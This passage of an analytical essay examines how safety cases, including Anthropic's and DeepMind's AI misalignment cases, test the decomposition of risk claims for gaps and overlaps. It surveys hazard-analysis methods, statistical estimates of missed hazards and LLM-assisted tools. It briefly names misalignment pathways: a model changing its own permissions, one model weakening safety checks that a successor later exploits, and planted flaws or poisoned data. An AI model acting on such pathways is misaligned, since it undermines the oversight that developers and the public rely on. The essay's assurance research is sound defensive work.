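Anthropic supports Claim 7 largely by saying that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that these are the pathways it found. The support takes up about two pages, compared with about nine for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3. Careful thought is a reason for some confidence, but like the signed record of a hazard analysis, the two pages would look much the same if the team had missed a pathway.

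METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the whole misalignment section for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR reworded some passages after hearing from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions during that process.

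Reviewers who work from a report alone can check whether the parts of Claim 5 overlap and try to think of a ninth pathway, but they can't discover one that depends on something the report leaves out, such as an automated tool that lets a model change its own permissions. To find that kind of pathway, they would need to look at the company's systems or talk to the people who run them. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, following an Anthropic announcement that describes greater access for outside evaluators.

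Readers of the public version depend on the company even more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was surprised by how much Anthropic chose to reveal, including some alarming things, and was moderately encouraged, but only on the assumption that the company had not quietly left out the worst.

### Where does the system end?

A list of pathways can be complete for one system and incomplete for a slightly larger one. The DeepMind reviewers couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the top claim was the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory, safety filters and the software that lets it work through a task in steps. The answer affects which harms belong on the list. A model with no memory can't easily continue a plan from one day to the next, so an author could reasonably leave out slow sabotage. If an engineer then gives it a file for notes, the list is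 incomplete, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Where people use the model matters just as much. DeepMind's safety case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and its products include Android, Chrome and Gmail. CrowdStrike's update did so much damage because it went straight to millions of computers. A model would have a similar channel if it helped prepare Android updates, but not if it helped write research papers. The reviewers judged that the case probably needed a high level of rigour, because the potential harm is severe, the model might be in use across Google, and people might not be able to control it reliably.

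A safety case also has a boundary in time. DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that, if one model stays below them, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach dangerous levels either. The reviewers find this troubling because DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities in question, such as an assistant's understanding of its own situation, which makes it more useful. They want the safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. Anthropic's report instead covers the position on 15 July 2026, so a model that the company finished in August needs a new assessment.

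An author who widens the boundary to include every employee, every product and every future model will never finish the list of pathways. An author can instead keep the boundary narrow, state it and enforce it. DeepMind could claim, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe for named research teams, without access to any channel that updates customers' devices, until a set date. Hawkins does the same by limiting the insulin pump to routine use. Both claims have the same weakness, because somebody has to make sure that people stay within the limit.

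Some safety case also has to cover harm that crosses the boundary between one model's case and the next. Suppose one model weakens a company's safety checks, and its successor exploits this a year later to cause severe harm. The first model caused no severe harm while it was in use, and the second did nothing to the checks, so each could have a sound safety case that omits this harm. Anthropic's third and fourth pathways address part of this problem by counting hidden flaws and poisoned data against the model that plants them. They don't cover harm that becomes possible because staff stop checking, when nothing has been planted.

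## How can people test a decomposition for gaps and overlaps?

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case tested its completeness by listing risk pathways themselves and comparing their list with the argument. Engineers have several other tests, most of them older and some numerical. No test can prove that a decomposition has no gaps, so it matters how likely each test is to find one.

### Starting from a hazard analysis

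The usual support for a side-claim such as "the list includes every hazard" is a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the safety case to cite the resulting list, with further side-claims that a competent team did the work and followed accepted practice. The choice of method also matters, because each method starts from a different description of the system:

| Method | Starts from | Question for the analyst | Easy to miss |
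|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | The intended behaviour of the design | How could the system deviate from this? | Harm from a system that behaves as intended |
| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | A list of components | How could this one fail, and what would follow? | Harm that takes two failures, or none |
| Fault-tree analysis | One known hazard | What could cause it? | Hazards that nobody has named |
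| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | A diagram of what controls what | When would this command, or its absence, be unsafe? | Harm through a link missing from the diagram |

A fault tree can support the claim that a list of causes is complete, but even a carefully built one can't support the claim that a list of hazards is complete.

### How much do the methods miss?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, so that every method was applied to every system once. For each task, the students had two hours of training and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

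Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them analysed it with FMEA and another with STPA.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service for patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots. They formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare, and the other used SWIFT, a form of structured brainstorming in which the facilitators ask "what if" questions about each step.

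| Comparison | Found | Missed, judging by what the others found |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | STPA 44%, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23% of all the requirements reported | STPA 30%, FMEA 37% and fault trees 60% of the types of requirement |
| Sulaman and colleagues | FMEA 21 hazards, STPA 22 | FMEA 9 of 30, STPA 8 of 30 |
| Potts and colleagues | SWIFT 61 risks, HFMEA 72 | SWIFT over half of HFMEA's list, and HFMEA over half of SWIFT's |

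The right-hand column is a minimum, because it can't include anything that every group missed. Even so, each analyst had missed about two-fifths of the hazards on the other's list for the car. At the clinic, the two lists also had little in common with the results of earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. Potts and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on either method alone.

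The students' results favour STPA, but less clearly than they first appear to. The percentages in the "found" column add up to 100%, so they only compare the lengths of the lists, and a long list may still omit the worst hazard. The types of requirement are a better guide to coverage, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took them partly from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, so they may suit her method. The comparison also rests on only nine group reports. STPA took the students longest, at 116 minutes on average against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, though on these averages it also produced the most requirements per minute.

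In the car and clinic studies, the analysts differed as well as the methods, so some of the difference between the lists probably comes from the people. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same hospital process. The groups mapped the process in similar ways, but only a few risks appeared on both lists. Having carried out an FMEA is therefore weak evidence that a list of hazards is complete. A second analysis, by different people using a different method, is likely to add hazards.

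### Attacking the side-claim

Reviewers can also start by assuming that something is missing and record this as a defeater against the side-claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a newly installed electric light. The parent claim is that the light is OK, and the sub-claims are that the bulb, switch and wiring are each OK. The side-claim is that these are the only cases to consider, and a reviewer attaches the defeater "there are overlooked cases" to it.

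In the software for Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. A doubt about a claim immediately makes it unsupported, even before anyone investigates the doubt. When the doubt is about the side-claim, the parent claim also becomes unsupported, and the effect spreads upwards to the top claim.

The reviewer builds an argument for the defeater. The bulb, the switch or the wiring might be OK now but fail soon, and any one of these would confirm the defeater. The electrician answers the first point with evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED, but nobody has answered the other two. The defeater is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted, and the top claim stays unsupported. Because "OK" should have included the near future, the author rewrites the argument with one branch for the present and another for a stated period of use.

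This gap was in the meaning of "OK", so searching for a fourth component would not have exposed it. Defeaters help with such problems because a reviewer can attach one to any part of an argument, including its definitions. People doing a hazard analysis usually take the definitions as given.

But a person or a language model has to identify the defeater first. Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater for an argument to a hazard for a system, which implies that a list of defeaters, like a list of hazards, can be incomplete. They leave methods of searching for defeaters to a separate report.

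In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues suggest that people writing a safety argument identify "assurance deficits", which are gaps in what anyone knows about a point in the argument, and consider what filling them would reveal. For example, if nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, they would estimate how likely a check is to find one. The delivery robot's developer may never have spoken to wheelchair users. If so, guessing their likely complaints should produce a defeater within minutes, and speaking to them would produce better ones.

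People disagree about whether the final reviewers should see the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague who says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide defeaters. But hiding them seems a mistake in a completeness check, because a reviewer who sees forty refuted doubts about components and none about ageing knows to ask about ageing.

### Refuting every reason for failure

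Eliminative argumentation turns this kind of attack into the main argument. The safety case's author states that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons it might be, and tries to refute them all. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed it into a method for safety cases. Engineers have since reported using it on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

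Confidence grows as the author removes named doubts, but only up to a point. Suppose assessors start with an 80% probability that the robot is safe. They assign 12% to its being unsafe for a reason on their list and 8% to its being unsafe for some other reason. If the developer conclusively refutes every reason on the list, and this reveals nothing about the others, the probability that the robot is safe becomes:

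0.80 / (0.80 + 0.08) ≈ 90.9%

To justify more confidence, the assessors must either name and remove more doubts or find evidence that bears on the unnamed ones, such as a long period of safe operation. A tally such as "12 of 12 doubts refuted" would hide this limit. It would also discourage people from looking for more doubts, because naming a new one would reduce the score to 12 of 13 even though the robot had not changed.

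The method depends on the same side-claim as an ordinary decomposition. For the light, the ordinary argument and the eliminative one need these premises:

- bulb OK ∧ switch OK ∧ wiring OK ⊃ light OK
- light faulty ⊃ bulb faulty ∨ switch faulty ∨ wiring faulty

(The symbol ∨ means "or".) If "faulty" means "not OK", these are the same premise written in two ways, so a missing cause would undermine both arguments equally. The benefit is psychological, because someone whose task is to find reasons for failure is less likely to notice only the favourable evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues value the approach for this reason, although they prefer positive arguments for the main case.

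### A quality claim for every decomposition

Reviewers attach defeaters where they have doubts, which may leave some decompositions unexamined. CASCADE, a method for arguing that a vehicle is secure against cyberattack, requires a check on every decomposition. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) describes how researchers developed it with Volvo Trucks. Each decomposition has at least one quality claim stating that it covers "all and only the relevant claims". Wherever evidence supports a claim, a second kind of quality claim states that the evidence gives an acceptable level of confidence. Whoever writes the case must support the quality claims too.

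Mohamad's example is a car's headlamp system, and the argument works through a series of lists:

- the assets to protect, which are the messages on the car's internal network and the headlamp system's built-in software
- the properties each asset needs, chosen from confidentiality, integrity and availability
- the threats to each property, such as a fake signal
- the paths an attacker could take, such as breaking into the navigation computer over the mobile network

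Mohamad checks the list of properties by considering what damage could occur, for example if the headlamps went out during a drive at night. This is a good test because it starts from the damage instead of the properties. If somebody can describe a kind of damage that none of the listed properties would prevent, the list has a gap.

The phrase "all and only" covers missing claims and irrelevant ones, but not overlaps. A fake message that switches off the headlamps breaches both the integrity of the message and the availability of the light, so it could appear under two relevant properties. Quality claims also don't address cases that the author excluded at the top of the argument. The example assumes that the headlamp system is physically protected, so the argument doesn't cover an attacker who prises out a headlamp to reach the wires behind it.

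Mohamad's review of 51 earlier studies of security cases found that few dealt with the quality of the argument, so CASCADE addresses an omission. There is less evidence that it works. A security expert at Volvo Trucks assessed it over several sessions, and *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) adds a case study at a large medical company. Both evaluations concern how well the method fits the companies' work and the standards they must meet, but they don't show how many gaps the quality claims would expose.

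### Estimating what two teams both missed

People can use the overlap between two lists of hazards to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

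Suppose one team lists 20 hazards for the robot and another, working separately, lists 15. Twelve hazards are on both lists, so the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different hazards. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the hazards, there must be 20 / 0.80 = 25. In general:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

So about two hazards are missing from both lists. The procedure has four steps:

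1. Agree on the boundary of the system and on what counts as one hazard.
2. Have the teams work without seeing each other's lists or sharing a facilitator.
3. Ask people from neither team to decide which entries describe the same hazard.
4. Calculate the total and compare it with the number of different hazards found.

The matching in the third step can change the answer a great deal:

| Hazards judged to be shared | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
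|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 22 | 23.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 11 | 24 | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |

Matching entries across lists is hard. When two of the researchers at the London clinic first compared the lists independently, their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They had to add a category for partial matches and discuss the rest. One difficulty was that the SWIFT group had a single entry for a patient who doesn't know about an invitation, while the HFMEA group had separate entries for invitations from the hospital and from the community clinic.

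The same formula gives 21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 35.5 hazards for the car system. The two lists together contain 30, so five or six may be missing from both. For the clinic, Potts and colleagues report that fewer than half of each group's risks were on the other's list. If the groups shared 30 risks, the most this allows, the formula gives a total of about 146, of which they found 103.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

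The formula assumes that a hazard one team missed is as easy for the other team to find as any other hazard. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everybody and others are obscure to everybody. Suppose the robot really has 40 hazards. Twenty are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other twenty are obscure, with a 10% chance. On average:

- each team finds 18 obvious hazards and 2 obscure ones, or 20 in total
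- the lists share 20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4 hazards
- the teams find 20 + 20 − 16.4 = 23.6 different hazards
- the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24.4

The calculated estimate is less than one missing hazard, but the true number is about 16. The lists agree closely because both teams found the obvious hazards, and the formula is based on the assumption that close agreement means the lists are thorough.

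*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes a blind spot of this kind. Groups of hospital staff used FMEA to study how patients receive the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups didn't include failures involving omitted doses, although staff reported these most often in the hospital trust's incident database. Comparing the groups' lists with the database revealed the gap, which comparing the lists only with each other could not have done.

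The estimate can also be far too high, for example if one team looks only for electrical faults and the other only for traffic accidents, so that their lists share very little. The figure of 35.5 may be too high because FMEA and STPA direct attention to somewhat different things, or too low because of shared blind spots. The estimate is most useful as a warning. When two capable teams with the same scope find few of the same hazards, the list is clearly unfinished, but a large overlap may only mean that the teams think alike. Choosing teams with different backgrounds reduces this risk. For the robot, the second team could include a wheelchair user, a firefighter and someone who repairs the robots.

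### Kinds of event seen only once

Once a system is in use, its own records can indicate how often to expect something new. The Good–Turing estimate came out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the number of kinds of event that have happened exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all events recorded

Suppose the robot's operators have recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into kinds, eight of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 8/200, or 4%. To see why, suppose that any one of the 200 incidents had been the last. It would have been the first of its kind only if the other 199 included none like it, which is true of eight of the 200. If the fleet has two incidents a day, the developer should expect a new kind about every 12 or 13 days.

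Capture–recapture estimates how many hazards are missing, while this method estimates how often the missing ones will occur. A thousand unseen kinds of incident could together account for only 1% of incidents. The method ignores severity, so it counts a robot stopping beside a puddle the same as a robot stopping on a railway line if each kind of incident has been seen once.

The result also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If every incident has its own detailed description, all 200 are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "collision" and "no collision", the estimate will be zero. The developer should define the kinds in advance, at the same level of detail as the hazard list. It can then also count the kinds of incident that were not on the list when they first happened, which directly tests the side-claim.

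This test also depends on future incidents resembling past ones. A software update, a new district or the first winter can introduce new kinds of incident at a higher rate than the old records suggest. The test also leaves out incidents that nobody records.

### How many trips does it take to meet every scenario?

A developer who already has a list of scenarios may want to know how long the robots must operate to meet all of them. This is the coupon-collector problem, named after the task of completing a set of coupons when each packet contains a random one. With k equally common scenarios and one scenario per trip, the average number of trips needed is:

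k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

For 50 scenarios, this comes to about 225 trips. The robots will meet the first 25 scenarios in about 34 trips, but the last scenario will take 50 trips on average, because only one trip in 50 will include it.

Real scenarios are not equally common, and nearly all the time is spent waiting for the rare ones to occur. Suppose the list includes 20 rare scenarios, such as a street flooded by a burst pipe, and each occurs on one trip in 10,000. Encountering all 20 takes about 36,000 trips on average, and about 60,000 for a 95% chance of success. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would need two months to make 60,000 trips. By then, the developer would have seen some of these scenarios only once or twice, which is far too few times to establish that the robot handles them safely.

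This calculation requires a finished list, so it can't expose a gap by itself. But the same records can test the list. If the developer fixes the list and then records 30,000 trips without meeting an unlisted scenario, it can be 95% confident that unlisted scenarios of every kind together occur on fewer than one trip in 10,000:

(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 5%

This result is stronger than a second opinion about the list because it doesn't depend on anyone imagining the missing scenarios. However, someone still has to notice an unlisted scenario when it occurs. For a fleet making 1,000 trips a day, the limit allows one unlisted scenario every ten days, which is good enough if the consequences are minor but not if they are fatal.

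### Looking for a case that fits two parts

Overlaps are easier to establish than gaps, because a single example is enough. A reviewer takes two parts of the decomposition and tries to describe a case that belongs to both. A decomposition with ten parts has 45 pairs, which a small group can check in a day.

Divisions that look exclusive by logic should be tested too. Hawkins and colleagues divide an insulin pump's infusions into "commanded" ones, which occur at the times and in the amounts the patient requests, and "uncommanded" ones. They point out that some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, so an attacker could send the pump an instruction. The patient didn't request the resulting dose, but the pump did receive a command and carry it out. Unless the definitions make clear which category this dose belongs to, the engineers working on commanded infusions and those working on uncommanded ones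 could both include it, or each group could leave it to the other.

A pump that delivers twice the requested dose is also hard to classify. The infusion is uncommanded under the definition because the amount is wrong, but many engineers would put it under the sub-claim about the risk of a "commanded infusion being in error".

Reviewers can test a decomposition systematically by asking two people to separately sort the same set of real and invented incidents into its parts. An incident that fits no part reveals a gap, and one that fits two reveals an overlap. If the two people put an incident in different parts, the definitions of those parts are probably unclear.

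For the delivery robot, the parts are trips with a collision alone, a battery fire alone, both, or neither. Suppose a robot hits a kerb in the morning, appears undamaged and finishes its deliveries. That night its battery catches fire on the charger. One person sorts this under "both", because the collision caused the fire. The other chooses "collision alone", because no fire occurred during the trip. The second answer is right if the unit is a trip, but then the fire fits none of the parts, because it happened between trips. In looking for an overlap, the two people have found a gap that leaves out the risk to those who work or live near the depot. The developer could change the unit from a trip to a full day, including charging, or add a sub-claim about the depot.

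### Tracing the evidence

Even if no case belongs to two parts, the sub-claims may share evidence. To check this, the author makes a table with a row for each item of evidence and a column for each sub-claim, and marks every place where the safety case relies on that item. For the robot, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Collision alone | Fire alone | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
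| Track tests with pedestrians | ✓ | | | |
| Simulations of the district | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Bench tests of the battery | | ✓ | | |
| Crash-and-fire test | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Fleet's incident records | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A row with several marks, such as the one for the crash-and-fire test, may mean that evidence is being counted twice. One test can support several claims, but someone should check that it is relevant to each. A test that crushes the battery provides little evidence about a fire that starts without a collision, so the mark under "fire alone" may need to be removed.

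The columns show where there is little evidence. For example, the only evidence about trips with neither a collision nor a fire comes from simulations and incident records, and this category includes every hazard that nobody listed.

The author should then trace each item to what it depends on, such as a survey, a simulator or a specification. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share the same underlying weakness. The robot's engineers planned both the track tests and the simulations from one survey of the district. If the operators' incident form also takes its categories from that survey, a hazard the surveyors overlooked may be missing from the simulations and have no category in the records. Both marks in the last column would then depend on the same survey. Adding an "other" box to the form, and having somebody read the entries, would make the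 records less dependent on what the surveyors noticed.

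## What can automated tools check?

Much of the work of testing a decomposition is repetitive, such as checking that every listed component has a sub-claim and checking again whenever the design changes. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control safety case that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A program could run such checks quickly, but only after somebody puts the claims into a form it can process.

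### Turning a sentence into data

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe a way to do this for Assurance 2.0 cases. Bloomfield and Rushby are among the co-authors. The method treats every claim as a statement that an object has a property in an environment. One of their examples is the claim that ArduCopter, the autopilot software for a small drone, is fit for purpose in its intended environment:

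- **Object:** the ArduCopter software
- **Property:** fit for purpose
- **Environment:** the intended environment

The author records these three items next to the ordinary sentence, and a plug-in for the drawing tool translates the whole case into a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, each argument step becomes a rule, and the top claim becomes a query.

The author has to settle some ambiguities when recording the items. For example, "The high-level and low-level requirements are consistent" could mean that the two sets agree with each other or that each set is free of contradictions. The tool has a different setting for each meaning.

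The translated case is written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions, and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them all. Murugesan and colleagues use the solver s(CASP), which works backwards from the question, so it can display the reasons for its answer. If the top claim doesn't follow, the user can ask the opposite question and get an explanation, such as an unresolved defeater.

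The solver can also look for contradictions. If an author writes a rule that nothing can have both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks", the solver will report any object described in the case as having both.

### Adequacy and completeness

Two of the checks look for missing claims. Murugesan and colleagues call a case adequate if it claims all the required properties for an object, and complete if it claims a given property for every object of a given type. For ArduCopter, their adequacy rule requires claims that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous. In their illustration, the last claim is missing. Their completeness rule requires a claim that each assessment of the system is finished, and the solver finds no such claim for the security assessment.

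Suppose the delivery robot's developer lists four components and requires three properties of each. A tick means that the safety case contains the sub-claim:

| Component | Fails safely | Works in rain | Resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Brake controller | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Battery | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Radio link | | | |

An adequacy check reads along a row. For the brake controller, it reports that nobody has claimed resistance to tampering. A completeness check reads down a column. For "fails safely", the program would be:

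```
component(camera).
component(brake_controller).
component(battery).
component(radio_link).

fails_safely(camera).
fails_safely(brake_controller).
fails_safely(battery).

gap(X) :- component(X), not fails_safely(X).
```

The last line means that X is a gap if X is a component and the program can't derive that X fails safely. When the user asks for a gap, the solver works through the components and returns `radio_link`. The developer had overlooked the link that lets a remote operator stop the robot.

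Here "not" means default negation, which treats a statement as false if nothing in the program establishes it. The radio link may in fact fail safely, but the safety case doesn't include that claim, and the check is meant to find missing claims.

A similar rule, which Murugesan and colleagues don't include, could find overlaps:

```
overlap(X) :- in_part(X,P), in_part(X,Q), P \= Q.
```

A solver can report any item that the author has assigned to two different parts. For example, it will find a recorded trip on which the robot crashed and caught fire if the author has filed that trip under both "collision alone" and "fire alone".

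### Objects that nobody listed

The table has no row for the charger, where the robot's battery could catch fire overnight. The program therefore has no fact about a charger, and the solver can't return one as a gap. Write L for the components on the list and T for the components that the robot really has:

- The check establishes that, for every x in L, the safety case claims that x fails safely.
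- The parent claim needs every x in T to fail safely.

The second statement follows from the first only if L contains every member of T and every claim is true. The check supports neither condition. It shows only that the claims cover everything on the list, so the completeness of the list remains a side-claim that needs its own evidence.

Murugesan and colleagues begin with an example in which a father has to decide whether a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. The argument covers Tim's driving but not the condition of Tim's car, a gap they say an evaluator should notice. Their solver could find this gap only if somebody had already listed the car or written a rule that requires a claim about it.

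How much this matters depends on where the list comes from. A developer could import the components from the factory's parts list, which would include the charger if the factory supplied it. No such record exists for hazards, so a program can check only the hazards that people thought to list. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases, but they don't report how many gaps it found.

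### Errors in translation

Entering an object, a property and an environment for hundreds of claims is tedious, so Murugesan and colleagues added a language model to extract them, with limited success. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tested this kind of translation on 285 claims from real safety cases. Google's Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into a sentence for comparison with the original:

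| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

Many of the details lost in translation were qualifiers. For example, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" lost the words "internal and external". A sub-claim about internal faults alone could then appear to cover the whole parent claim, even though it leaves out external conditions.

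Translating back doesn't expose every mistake. If the model turned "the assessment was performed" into "the assessment is adequate", translating that back would also give "adequate". The two versions would match but both be wrong, so a person still has to compare them with the original claim.

### Tools that fill every slot

Some tools aim for completeness by creating an empty slot for everything the author must consider. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* provides spreadsheets with six headings for each stage of development: man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. The spreadsheets are meant to supply input to software that draws the diagrams. The paper describes the resulting claims as mutually exclusive, but a mislabelled training image could belong under "man", because a person labelled it, or under "material", because it is part of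 the data. Software that checks for empty cells would not detect this overlap.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further with a language model that carries out STPA, the hazard analysis based on a diagram of what controls what. For each command in the diagram, the tool creates four slots, one for each way a command can be unsafe. For example, a robot given the command "stop" might not receive it, receive it when stopping is dangerous, receive it too early or too late, or obey it for too long or too short a time. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

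Tetteh and colleagues say that the four types are covered "by construction", which is true for every command in the diagram. But the language model also writes the lists of losses and hazards and draws the diagram, with no slots to guide it. If it leaves the charger out of the diagram, the analysis will look complete but include no commands to the charger.

They also found that counting shared words matched far fewer entries across two models' lists than comparing meanings with a second language model did. The difference was 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Counting shared words would therefore inflate a capture–recapture estimate of what both models missed.

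### Confidence reasoning graphs

Language models can also write the decomposition. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, do this for a narrower question than safety: did an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, complete its task? Their method borrows its structure from safety cases and has four stages:

1. A language model divides the claim "the agent succeeded" into sub-claims, and divides those in turn, down to at most five levels.
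2. It attaches evidence from the record of the agent's work to each sub-claim at the bottom. The evidence may support the sub-claim, undermine it, or show that nobody verified it.
3. A model estimates the probability that each bottom sub-claim is true.
4. The program multiplies these probabilities.

The sub-claims at each division should be individually necessary, jointly sufficient and independent given the record. Suppose an agent had to fix a program that calculates averages. The claim that it succeeded could be split into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". Both must be true for the fix to succeed, and together they are enough.

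This is stricter than the rule for a safety case, whose sub-claims only have to be sufficient. Necessity matters because the method estimates the probability of success itself, and an unnecessary sub-claim would lower that estimate. The independence condition justifies the multiplication.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by agents using three different models. They compared it with simply asking a model how confident it was that the agent had succeeded. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so 0.09 means nine percentage points:

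| | Software repairs | Office workflows | Long tasks with supplied instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 900 | 975 | 219 |
| Actual success rate | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, with the graph | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the graph | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The large improvement is mostly in the level of confidence. The graphs did much less to separate successes from failures. Given one successful and one failed software repair, Qwen ranked the successful one higher 66% of the time when asked directly and 57% of the time with the graph. The two methods were about equal on the other two kinds of task.

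The largest improvement came when the model scored each bottom sub-claim separately and the program multiplied the scores. On a separate set of 495 runs, this gave an error of 0.10, compared with 0.38 when the model was told to think in terms of sub-claims and 0.35 when it built the whole graph and then gave one overall estimate. The error also depended on the rule for combining scores. For office workflows, averaging the scores on the same graphs gave an error of 0.51, the sum of doubts gave 0.22 and the product gave 0.13.

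### Did the sub-claims meet the conditions?

King and colleagues did measure this, on a sample of 300 graphs. Three language models acted as judges, with no human check. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest average score that any judge gave:

| Condition | Tasks | Graphs by GPT-5.6 Sol | Graphs by Qwen-3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-claims are jointly sufficient | Software repairs | 92–99% | 67–82% |
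| Each sub-claim is necessary | Office workflows | 65–80% | 42–64% |
| Neither of two sub-claims implies or contradicts the other | All three kinds | 81–96% | 77–97% |

These are shares of individual checks, so a graph with several divisions is less likely to pass every one.

The test in the last row is the closest the study comes to testing independence, and King and colleagues acknowledge that passing it doesn't establish independence. "The brakes work" and "the camera works" pass because neither implies the other, but a single flat battery would make both false.

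GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-claims were sufficient and necessary more often than Qwen's, but its confidence estimates were less accurate. This may be partly because the models also scored the sub-claims. Errors can cancel too, because a missing sub-claim raises the product of the sub-claim probabilities and an unnecessary one lowers it. So a well-calibrated total is poor evidence that a decomposition has no gaps.

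People also did some of the dividing. The instructions for software tasks define success as meeting every requirement in the issue and introducing no new faults, which gave the model the first division. An agent's task usually comes with a statement of what the user wants, but "acceptably safe" has no such definition.

Writing the sub-claims down can help a user see why an estimate is wrong. In one case, an agent entered a status that the system didn't allow, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph recorded the mistake but not the correction, so the sub-claim about following policy got a score of 0.10 and the overall estimate fell to 0.08. A user could trace the low figure to that step, find the correction and overrule the estimate.

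### Doubts proposed by language models

Most research on using language models to find gaps asks the models for defeaters, the doubts that a reviewer attaches to an argument. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024), an early test, compared GPT-3.5's doubts with 123 that people had written about the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half and missed fewer than 15%. The ones it missed tended to concern unstated assumptions, such as whether a monitor was listening to the right signal. It also found five reasonable doubts that the analysts had overlooked, including that birds might attack the drone and force it to keep dodging.

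A low miss rate is of little use if the good suggestions are buried among bad ones. Viger, Murphy and colleagues generated 171 defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control, and Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, adds results from eight practitioners who used the method in their own work. The rate of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one:

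| Standard for a useful defeater | Share that met it |
|---|---|
| Not hopelessly irrelevant or incoherent | About 95% |
| Specific about what is wrong, where and why | About 52% |
| Added to the safety case by the practitioners | About 32% |
| Confirmed by the case's developers as a reasonable doubt or an error | 25% |

By these standards, between 5% and 75% of the suggestions were false alarms. A false alarm may still be a sensible doubt that is vague or answered elsewhere in the case.

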